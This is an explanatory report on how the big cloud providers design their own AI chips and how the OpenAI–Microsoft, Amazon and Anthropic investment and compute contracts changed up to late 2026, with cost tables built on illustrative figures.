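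Amazon built Ergo for software engineering and business agents, and emphasizes its speed. On Bedrock, the model writes more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3. A new chip, Trainium3SR, raises that to 2,200. It uses SRAM, a fast type of memory that shortens the wait for data each time the model produces a token. An agent that takes hundreds of steps to fix a program would finish much sooner. Ergo also gives Amazon a large model to run on Trainium that no outside lab can withdraw. Otherwise, Amazon depends on Anthropic and OpenAI to use its chips.

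### Oracle: other companies' chips

Oracle does not design its own AI accelerators. It used to own a large stake in Ampere, which designs general-purpose processors, but sold it in 2025. That December, it said that designing its own chips was no longer strategic and that it would follow a policy of "chip neutrality", buying whatever its customers wanted. In practice, it rents out mostly Nvidia GPUs and some from AMD.

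Because Oracle does not make its own accelerators, it pays its suppliers' markup on every one it uses and cannot respond to high Nvidia prices by using more in-house chips. But it can also offer a rival's chips without competing against a product of its own. It is much harder to imagine Amazon or Microsoft partnering with Google to offer TPU systems, as Oracle has.

### Why a cloud designs its own chips

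Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make, and Xie and colleagues see those markups as Amazon's opportunity. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud provider spends $1 billion designing a chip that costs $10,000 to make and does half the work of a $30,000 GPU. Two of these chips replace one GPU and save $10,000, so the provider recovers the design cost once it has replaced 100,000 GPUs with 200,000 of its own chips. According to Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026), Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds. At that rate AWS would install 200,000 in a little over a month, although its count includes chips from other makers. A small provider might never install that many, which is one reason why only the largest firms design accelerators.

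The example leaves out electricity. If each of the cloud's own chips draws as much power as the GPU, a data centre full of them does half the work of one full of GPUs, and the lost rent could easily exceed the saving. A provider that is short of power therefore cares about performance per watt at least as much as performance per dollar. Microsoft said in July that running MAI models on Maia 200 gave 40% better performance per watt, though it did not say compared with what. If that gain applied to a whole site, it could answer 40% more requests with the same power supply.

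Designing a chip also gives a cloud provider a second source of supply. Manufacturing capacity limits how many GPUs Nvidia can sell, and a provider with its own chip depends less on how Nvidia allocates them. It can also ask Nvidia for a better price. But the three providers still depend heavily on outside suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both Amazon's chips and Nvidia's best ones, so a problem at its factories would affect both. All three providers also keep buying GPUs. In April, Pichai called Nvidia's GPUs a core part of Google's range, and Microsoft expects to be among the first clouds to install the next systems from both Nvidia and AMD.

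### Moving a model from one chip to another

A cloud provider that owns its chip can also benefit because leaving becomes expensive for a lab once it has adapted its software to the chip. This effect is strongest if only one cloud offers the chip.

The expense comes from the layers of software between a model and its chip. Researchers write a model in a framework, a programming toolkit that lets them describe each calculation without saying how a particular chip should do it. Jassy recalled in October that people had expected Google's framework, TensorFlow, to dominate, and said that PyTorch is now much bigger. PyTorch works with most accelerators, so this top layer moves between chips fairly easily. A compiler then translates the description into instructions for one type of chip. Each chipmaker has its own compiler, such as Google's XLA or the one in Amazon's Neuron package. For the heaviest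 calculations, engineers usually write small routines, called kernels, by hand. Kernels arrange the numbers so that the chip's fastest memory always holds the ones needed next, and a kernel tuned for one chip's memory may run slowly on another or not at all.

The model also has to be split across many chips, which pass results to one another. The best way to divide it depends on how fast the connections are and which chips they join. Engineers often store the model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, but chips differ in which of these shorter formats they handle well. After moving a model to different chips, engineers have to run the same questions on both systems to check that the answers have not become worse.

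Ergo shows how a model's design and the chip's software affect each other. Inside each expert, most open models use a formula that needs an extra multiplication and extra parameters. Ergo uses a simpler one, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. Xie and colleagues write that its main benefit is speed, because software can combine it with neighbouring steps and skip the zeros. They knew of no other leading open model that uses it, so other companies' routines for such models may need changes before Ergo runs at full speed on their chips.

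Ergo's weights are open, so no contract stops customers from running it on Nvidia GPUs, and two widely used programs for running open models, vLLM and SGLang, support it. But Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, said it was a little unclear how easy this would be at first, since Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips. Customers can leave Amazon and keep using Ergo, but it may run more slowly or cost more elsewhere.

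Inference is easier than training to move to a different kind of chip, because engineers need only one fast and accurate way to run the finished model. Training software also has to synchronize thousands of chips and handle chip failures and small numerical errors that build up. A lab that switches chips mid-project could delay its next model, which would probably cost more than the engineers' salaries.

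The largest labs seem to treat the work of supporting several kinds of chip as a normal part of doing business. OpenAI's models run on both Nvidia GPUs and Maia 200, and OpenAI has also ordered Trainium. Claude can run on Trainium or Nvidia GPUs in the same on-premises service, and Anthropic is buying gigawatts of both TPU and Trainium capacity.

| | Large lab | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on accelerators | $5 billion | $10 million |
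| Saving if another chip is 20% cheaper | $1 billion a year | $2 million a year |
| Engineers for six months, at $1 million each a year | 100, costing $50 million | 5, costing $2.5 million |
| One month of paying for both chips | $417 million | $0.8 million |
| Time to recover the cost | under 6 months | about 20 months |

These figures are again invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Engineering effort does not grow in proportion to spending, so it is a small cost for a large lab and a heavy one for a smaller company. After 20 months, a new generation of chips will probably be on sale, which will change the calculation. Dependence on a provider's chips is therefore likely to hold smaller customers best, while a frontier lab is held more by long contracts and the shortage of alternatives. The lab's largest switching cost is the month of paying for two sets of chips, assuming it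 can find the second set.

It also depends on how closely the model fits the chip. A lab that wants to be able to leave has to avoid design choices that work well on only one accelerator, so it gives up some speed. Google and Microsoft have less reason to hold back when they design Gemini for the TPU or MAI for Maia. They get the full benefit of a close fit, but their models become harder to run well on other hardware.

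### Selling chips outside the owner's cloud

Until this year customers who wanted TPUs had to rent them from Google Cloud. In April Pichai said Google would begin delivering them to the data centres of a select group of customers, and named AI labs and financial trading firms among the sources of demand. By October sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to Haranas, and Google had agreed to supply systems through both Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure company. Kurian said a system includes chips, networking and compiler software. Google Cloud's revenue growth in the third quarter therefore includes equipment sales as well as rent. Kurian described growth without the TPU systems as very strong but did not give the figure.

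Amazon is about a year behind. Jassy said in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, because customers kept asking for it. Until then, AWS operates any Trainium servers in customers' buildings. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* that Amazon had not disclosed the terms.

| Chip | Where a customer can use it in December 2026 | Announced for later |
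|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google Cloud; own data centre | Wider supply through Oracle and Crux AI |
| Trainium | AWS; own building, with AWS operating the servers | Sales outside AWS from late 2027 |
| Maia | Indirectly, when Microsoft runs a model on it | – |

A lab that had adapted its software to Google's TPU used to have to rewrite it for another chip to leave Google Cloud. If the lab can buy TPU systems or rent them from Oracle, it can leave and keep its software. That puts it closer to the position of Nvidia's customers, who are tied to Nvidia's software but can rent its GPUs from almost any provider. It also gives the lab more bargaining power when its cloud contract comes up for renewal.

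The lab still depends on Google as a chip maker, and may come to depend on it more. More companies will write software for the TPU if they can use it in more places, and all of them will need Google for the next generation of chips and for compiler updates. Google also still decides who may buy. It does lose some control over machines it has sold, because it can give a cloud customer fewer chips when a contract ends but can't take back a system in a buyer's own data centre.

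Selling chips can also create conflict within a company. Since the reorganisation in December 2025, Annapurna has reported to Jassy separately from AWS and has its own profit and loss account, according to Xie and colleagues. It would earn money by selling Trainium to a competing cloud, which could then take customers from AWS. If AWS is short of chips, it also cannot rent out the ones sold outside the company. If it is short of power instead, a buyer with its own electricity takes chips that AWS could not have switched on yet, so AWS gives up much less.

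## OpenAI: from one exclusive cloud to several

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only supplier of computing power, so for years OpenAI had to run everything on Azure. The two companies have since rewritten their agreement several times. By December 2026 OpenAI was renting machines from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, and it can now run its work on Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon chips.

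### What "exclusive" covered

Microsoft's exclusivity included several separate rights. It was the sole supplier of OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI rented every machine from Azure. It was also the only cloud provider allowed to sell OpenAI's models, so a bank could get them on Azure but not on Amazon's Bedrock. The bank could also buy from OpenAI directly, but OpenAI's API ran on Azure too, so Microsoft still earned rent on the machines.

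Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology, which lets it build OpenAI's models into products such as Copilot. While the licence was exclusive, OpenAI could not give Amazon or Google the same rights. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models. Several of Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most work at least as well as people do.

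The companies could change one of these rights without changing the others. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Google agreed in the summer of 2025 to run some of OpenAI's services on its cloud. At that point Google was only renting machines to OpenAI, and its own customers still couldn't buy OpenAI's models from it.

| Date | Supply of computing power | Sale of OpenAI's models by clouds | Licence to OpenAI's technology | Revenue share | AGI |
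|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Microsoft is the preferred partner | Planned, for some technology | Not public | Licence stops short of AGI |
| September 2020 | Azure only | OpenAI sells GPT-3 through its own API | Exclusive for GPT-3 | Not public | Same |
| January 2023 | Azure only | Azure only | Exclusive | OpenAI pays a reported 20%; Microsoft also pays OpenAI | Same |
| January 2025 | Azure has a right of first refusal on new capacity | Azure only | Exclusive, to 2030 | Both ways, to 2030 | Same |
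| 28 October 2025 | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure | Azure only until AGI, with exceptions | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032 | OpenAI pays until AGI; Microsoft still pays OpenAI | Independent panel must confirm it |
| 27 April 2026 | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner | Any cloud, with OpenAI's products first on Azure | Non-exclusive, to 2032 | OpenAI pays to 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | No effect on payments |

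### From sole supplier to first refusal

In 2019, when OpenAI was a research organisation with almost nothing to sell, Microsoft invested $1 billion in it and OpenAI moved its work to Azure. A year later Microsoft exclusively licensed GPT-3, the language model behind OpenAI's first commercial API. In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment, reported in the press as $10 billion, and Azure became the sole host for OpenAI's research, products and API.

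For about the next three years, Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling OpenAI's models. Its exclusive right was less valuable because OpenAI also sold access to them directly. The Information found that businesses bought more access from OpenAI than from Microsoft in that period. But Microsoft also earned money from the direct sales, because it rented computing to OpenAI and received a share of its revenue.

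Microsoft first lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft was willing or able to build, and in January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. On the same day, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right for a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go to another provider only if Microsoft declined to supply it.

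A right of first refusal is less valuable when computing power is scarce. Microsoft could use it only for capacity it could deliver, and it was already turning some customers away. The right still let Microsoft, unlike any other cloud provider, take the orders it found most attractive and leave the rest to Oracle or Google.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI began as a non-profit whose stated mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Its early agreement with Microsoft therefore covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This limit was meant to stop a single investor from controlling a technology that powerful.

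The AGI clause was a problem as a commercial term because OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI, and it would benefit from doing so. The definition of AGI was also vague enough to argue about for years. Press reports in late 2024 said that the companies had also privately agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to earn roughly $100 billion in profit. That was easier to measure, but it had little to do with what most researchers mean by AGI.

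In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would continue until 2032, including for models made after AGI, with unspecified "appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would still end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology and the API. Nadella told investors on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call that the exclusive rights would last until AGI or through 2030.

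Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were also still tied to AGI, and would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. As the companies defined them, these rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, as well as models meant only for internal use. Model weights, model architecture and the code for running or adjusting a model did not count as research, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those for longer.

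Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), so the payments no longer depend on AGI. Foley takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone. That is clearly right for the revenue share, and the API exclusivity that AGI would have ended no longer exists. The announcement did not mention research rights, so the October rule may still apply to them.

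### October 2025: a stake and a large order

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily and eventually sell shares to the public. It needed Microsoft's agreement, which gave Microsoft bargaining power. In September the companies signed a non-binding memorandum and released few details (Fortune, 2025). They announced the final agreement on 28 October.

Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft valued the stake at about $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which gave shares to other investors. Nadella told investors that Microsoft had made roughly ten times its investment, which fits the $13 billion it had committed. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of that, according to CentrumXP, a Polish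 technology site that cited Microsoft's annual filing.

Most of the tenfold gain is not in Microsoft's profits because Microsoft uses the equity method for this investment. It records its share of OpenAI's profits or losses rather than the market value of its stake. Microsoft reported a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, mostly a dilution gain from the restructuring. Such a gain can arise when a company issues new shares at a high price, because an older investor then owns a smaller percentage of a company with more money in it.

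OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. This was probably good for Microsoft, which traded a chance to win OpenAI's next order for a commitment larger than Azure's revenue for the previous two years. The risk is that OpenAI may not be able to pay.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted this. The large MAI launch in June 2026 followed this change. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone declared it, the resulting models would still have to stay below a computing power threshold. Microsoft said this threshold was well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

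OpenAI gained some exceptions to Azure's exclusive right to sell its models. It could now offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud, and release some models with open weights. It could also develop products with other companies, though any that were APIs had to run on Azure. Other kinds of product could run on any cloud. The companies also excluded OpenAI's future consumer hardware from Microsoft's licence.

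According to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*, which summarised earlier reporting by The Information, OpenAI had told some investors that Microsoft's share of its revenue would fall from just under 20% to about 8% by 2030. Microsoft would get a third of the restructured company in return. Microsoft got close to a third before dilution, but the October agreement did not cut the rate and only spread the payments over a longer period.

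### Amazon's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, less than a week after Microsoft lost its right of first refusal. AWS would supply machines for OpenAI's own work, such as running ChatGPT and training models. The deal did not conflict with Azure's remaining rights, because AWS was not selling OpenAI's models.

The agreement that Amazon and OpenAI announced in February 2026 went much further. Amazon committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion to its AWS contract over eight years, bringing the total to $138 billion. It also planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

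AWS also became what Quartz calls the "sole outside cloud distributor" of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. That leaves OpenAI free to sell Frontier itself. OpenAI therefore granted a new exclusive arrangement, for a single product, while it was trying to loosen an existing one.

Much of Amazon's investment could come back to it as cloud fees. If Amazon invests the full $50 billion, that would cover half of OpenAI's extra spending on AWS, and Amazon would own shares as well. Amazon still has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. The arrangement also makes OpenAI's order weaker evidence of demand than an order of the same size from a customer spending its own profits. Amazon also gets a second frontier lab using Trainium, which had depended heavily on Anthropic.

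Selling a product built on OpenAI's models through AWS was difficult while Azure still had exclusive rights to the API. Under the October terms, whether this was allowed depended on whether the product was an API. OpenAI could run an application such as ChatGPT anywhere, but a service that lets AWS customers build their own agents on OpenAI's models looks a lot like an API.

Amazon and OpenAI's solution depended on the difference between stateless and stateful services. With a stateless API, a customer's software sends everything the model needs in each request, and the server keeps nothing for the next one. A stateful service keeps information between requests. If an agent is checking 500 invoices for a company, for example, the service keeps track of which ones the agent has finished, what it found, which files it may open and which tools it is using. Amazon and OpenAI planned to offer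 a "stateful runtime environment" of this kind through Bedrock.

On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure was still the only cloud for stateless API calls to OpenAI's models, including any calls that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. They also said that OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure. AWS could sell Frontier, but the product would therefore run at least partly on a rival's machines.

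The distinction is less clear at the technical level. An agent that checks 500 invoices calls the model many times, sending text in and getting text back each time, while the software around the model stores the memory. A strict reading of Azure's rights would treat each model call as a stateless API call that must run on Azure. A looser reading would treat the calls as parts of a larger agent service, which is what the customer is buying. Billions of dollars in sales could depend on which reading a court accepts.

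Microsoft evidently had doubts about the looser one. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI for breaching its exclusive rights, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. The companies tried to settle out of court, Windows Central reported, and Microsoft never sued. Without a ruling or the full contract, outsiders can't tell who would have won.

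### April 2026: Microsoft sells its exclusivity

The companies settled the question on 27 April by dropping the disputed right. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same terms. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. They still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need, and the companies did not announce how long Azure's head start lasts. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but OpenAI can now license that technology to others.

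In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The table shows how this changes what both companies earn when a customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model. It assumes that running the model costs $40, that the revenue shares are 20% in each direction, that Amazon takes half of the gross profit on Bedrock, as it reportedly has with Claude, and that OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its Bedrock income. Of these assumptions, only OpenAI's 20% payment to Microsoft comes from reporting about this contract. The table ignores any payment that OpenAI made on the $20 it received from Foundry.

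| Where the customer buys | Microsoft's share | OpenAI's share | Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, before 27 April 2026 | $40 | $20 | – |
| Foundry, now | $60 | $0 | – |
| OpenAI directly, before the cap | $20, plus any rent | $40 | – |
| OpenAI directly, after the cap | Only any rent | $60 | – |
| Bedrock, before the cap | $6 | $24 | $30 |
| Bedrock, after the cap | $0 | $30 | $30 |

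If the announced terms are complete, OpenAI now earns nothing when a customer buys its models on Foundry, so it has a strong reason to send that customer to its own API, to Bedrock or to Google. Microsoft has the opposite incentive. It also has a new reason to sell OpenAI's models rather than Claude, because it has to share its Claude revenue with Anthropic. The private contract may include terms that weaken these incentives, such as a minimum payment.

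OpenAI accepted this because it wanted customers who already used other clouds. Denise Dresser, its head of revenue, had told staff in a memo that month that the original partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers, CNBC reported. The amendment allowed OpenAI's models to appear on Bedrock, and Amazon and OpenAI no longer had to defend the distinction between stateless and stateful services.

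Foley's colleagues at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, saw advantages for both sides. David Berry said Microsoft could now pick the best models to offer, and OpenAI had to be among the best to attract cloud providers. He also thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. Wes Miller expected the change to ease regulators' concerns about lock-in, but also saw it as an admission that neither company was clearly leading any more.

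It makes sense that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in return for a permanent saving on its own sales, because the sales advantage from exclusivity was shrinking. Claude was already available on all three big clouds, so keeping OpenAI off Bedrock might have sent customers to Anthropic rather than to Azure. The exclusivity would also have expired by 2030. And Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it gains a little when Amazon sells OpenAI's models.

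### The 20% rate and the $38 billion cap

The companies said in April that the percentage would stay the same and that there would be a total cap, but they have published neither number.

In 2025, Muppidi and Holmes reported in The Information (*OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*) that OpenAI's original agreement set Microsoft's revenue share at 20% through 2030. In April 2026, a source told CNBC that the amendment left this rate unchanged. Several outlets have repeated the figure, but most of their reports trace back to these two newsrooms and their unnamed sources.

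The cap has a clearer origin. The Information first reported its size on 11 May 2026, in an article by the same two reporters. On the same day Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) credited the figure to The Information, which had cited one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters did not confirm it separately. Later articles that give $38 billion as a fact are therefore probably relying on a single source. (The amount happens to match OpenAI's first AWS contract, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

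The Information estimated that OpenAI could have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 without a cap. At a 20% revenue share, that implies total sales of $675 billion. On those sales, a $38 billion cap would save OpenAI $97 billion and lower the average rate to 5.6%, below the 8% that OpenAI had wanted by 2030. The cap would save much less if OpenAI missed its targets badly, and nothing if sales came to $190 billion or less, because 20% of $190 billion is $38 billion.

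PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028. That would fit sales of, for example, $35 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027 and $95 billion in 2028, if payments count toward the cap from 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would then stop two years before the announced date. PitchBook also argues that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation depends on the cap, because without it OpenAI could not break even before its infrastructure bills peak. It notes that nobody outside the companies knows what terms will apply after 2030.

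As a shareholder, Microsoft recovers part of what it gave up. If OpenAI keeps an extra $97 billion and Microsoft owns 27% of the company, Microsoft's indirect share is roughly $26 billion. OpenAI will probably spend the money on computing power, possibly including some from Azure, rather than pay it out to shareholders.

### How much OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI in its annual report for the year to June 2026. It received $24.1 billion, including Azure services and the revenue share, or about 7% of its total revenue. In the following quarter, to September, it received $10 billion, or about 11%. In the quarter to March, no customer had accounted for more than 10%. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, pointed out that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made that quarter from each of Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licences and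 Surface devices combined.

Most of the $10 billion must be for computing power. OpenAI's forecast of $40 billion in annualised revenue suggests that its sales over the summer were below $10 billion. At 20%, Microsoft's revenue share would be less than $2 billion, which leaves more than $8 billion for Azure and anything else OpenAI buys. If Microsoft counts all of that as Azure revenue, OpenAI accounts for about a quarter of Azure's $33.2 billion. At that pace, OpenAI would take nearly eight years to spend the extra $250 billion it has committed.

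OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of its average payments over the year. Since the payments were growing quickly, the debt was probably less than three months of recent bills, which is not unusual for a big business customer. The debt doesn't suggest on its own that OpenAI was struggling to pay.

The revenue figures leave out Microsoft's costs. Microsoft has to pay for the chips and data centres that OpenAI uses, and it has not published its profit on them. The Information estimated that Microsoft had earned more than $30 billion in revenue from services related to OpenAI's technology, more than double what it invested. Comparing the two is a poor way to judge the return, because much of the revenue is spent on running the services. The estimate also includes sales of Microsoft's own products that use OpenAI's models, whereas the $24.1 billion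 is what Microsoft earned from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI.

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is easy to overstate. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis based on Microsoft's filings, but the calculation is necessarily rough. The $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI is a total for the past year, while the $37 billion that Microsoft reported for its AI business in April is an annualised figure. Dividing the first by the second gives 65%, but nobody outside Microsoft knows whether both cover the same sales. OpenAI is still clearly Microsoft's largest AI customer, and its share of Microsoft's total revenue is rising.

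OpenAI depends on Microsoft too. In a document for investors, it warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure. Such documents list a very wide range of risks, so the warning is weak evidence of a quarrel.

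### Why the licence is "free"

On Microsoft's earnings call two days after the April amendment, an analyst asked its finance chief, Amy Hood, why profit margins were holding up despite the cost of AI. One reason she gave was that technology from Microsoft's partnerships is "obviously free to us for a long time". She did not name OpenAI, but Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 and fits her description.

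"Free" here means that Microsoft pays no fee each time it uses a model. It still pays for chips and electricity, and it gave up a lot to get the licence, including the money it invested. When Copilot checks the accountant's budget with an OpenAI model, Microsoft pays only to run the model, as it would with one of its own.

This weakens the argument that Microsoft should develop MAI models to save money. The savings it reports in Excel probably come mostly from using a small model, and OpenAI makes small models too. A stronger reason is that MAI gives Microsoft bargaining power, because the licence ends in 2032 and Microsoft would have to negotiate its renewal.

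Microsoft can also adapt the OpenAI technology it licenses, because the October 2025 terms left it with rights to the weights and to the code for adjusting them. Nadella said in April that Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and cut costs. His example was Researcher, a Copilot agent that now reasons for longer on more complex requests. Ordinary customers of OpenAI's API can make some changes of this kind, but they do not get the weights of OpenAI's closed models.

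Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but may not cover OpenAI's best models. Under the October terms, a model that OpenAI keeps for internal use or research counts as research, and Microsoft's rights to research end by 2030 at the latest. If OpenAI kept its strongest models private, for example to speed up its own research, it could withhold them from Microsoft once those rights end.

### After April

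The April terms still appear to be in force. The companies have not announced another amendment, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment as part of the partnership in late October. The size of the cap and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI both became public after April.

Under the new terms, Microsoft has agreed that OpenAI may sell everything through any cloud, but this does not cancel OpenAI's promise to Amazon of the sole right to distribute Frontier. If that promise stands, Google and Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models, but a customer who wants Frontier from a cloud provider has to go to AWS. OpenAI's products are also supposed to reach Azure first. Both promises can hold if "first on Azure" refers to where a product runs and Amazon's right refers to who sells it, which is how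 the companies handled Frontier in February.

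## Anthropic: one lab supplied by three rival clouds

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took investment from Google and Amazon in 2023 and agreed to take investment from Microsoft in 2025. It now rents computing power from all three, and all three sell Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, started with one cloud provider and took seven years to win the right to sell through all the others. Anthropic's contracts are also easier to study than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to describe them to investors before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

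### What each company agreed

Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Much of this money was in convertible notes, loans that the lender can turn into shares at a pre-agreed price. The notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). In November, Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83.

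Amazon and Anthropic extended their partnership in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Amazon had invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon's total investment had reached $18 billion by October, so Amazon seems to have already paid $5 billion of the additional amount. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the other $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

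Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, and was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips in April. Amazon said the deal also covers tens of millions of Graviton cores.

Google started smaller, investing about $3 billion by 2025. In October 2025 Anthropic ordered up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion tied to milestones (Fortune, 2026). By November it had invested about $23 billion in total, and it bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That purchase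 can count toward the remaining commitment, so about $10 billion may be left. Google can defer payments if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always beaten them, but outsiders can't check by how much because the companies blacked out the targets in the published contracts, as *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found.

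Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. It has also ordered more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for 2028 to 2031, which it expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. In May it described an agreement with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that works on the TPU, for 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs.

In a joint deal in November 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, without publishing any milestones. Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure and could contract for up to a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems. Its minimum Azure commitment has since risen to $44.9 billion. Microsoft also joined the $26 billion private sale in November 2026. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, leaving $6 billion for Microsoft and four chip companies.

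| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested by late November 2026 | About $18 billion | About $33 billion | Up to $5 billion, plus part of $6 billion |
| Further money | Up to $15 billion, on capacity milestones | Perhaps $10 billion, on revenue targets and other conditions | None announced |
| Ownership after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% | Not public |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
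| Average per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Power | Up to 5 GW | Over 1 GW agreed in 2025; 5 GW with Broadcom in 2026 | Up to 1 GW |
| Main chips | Trainium | TPU | Nvidia GPUs |
| Title | Primary cloud provider and training partner | None | None |
| Rights over Claude | Runs and sells it | Runs and sells it | Sells it; Anthropic runs it |

The minimums come from Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 2 November, and the yearly averages from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than it promised with Amazon or Google, it pays the difference. It can end a contract only if the provider seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, except that it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered.

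### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but cannot vote their shares. They hold Class N shares, which Anthropic created mainly for its business partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally gain a vote only when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a single special share. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board, on which neither cloud provider has a seat.

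Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its remaining notes, Lichtenberg writes. Its contract stops conversions that would take it above 12%, and Google's sets a limit of 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon's 14.6% stake is already above 12%, so the contract must count shares differently, perhaps by including those that employees and others could still receive. Fortune's $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares in all, and Amazon's 1.94 billion are about 11% of those.

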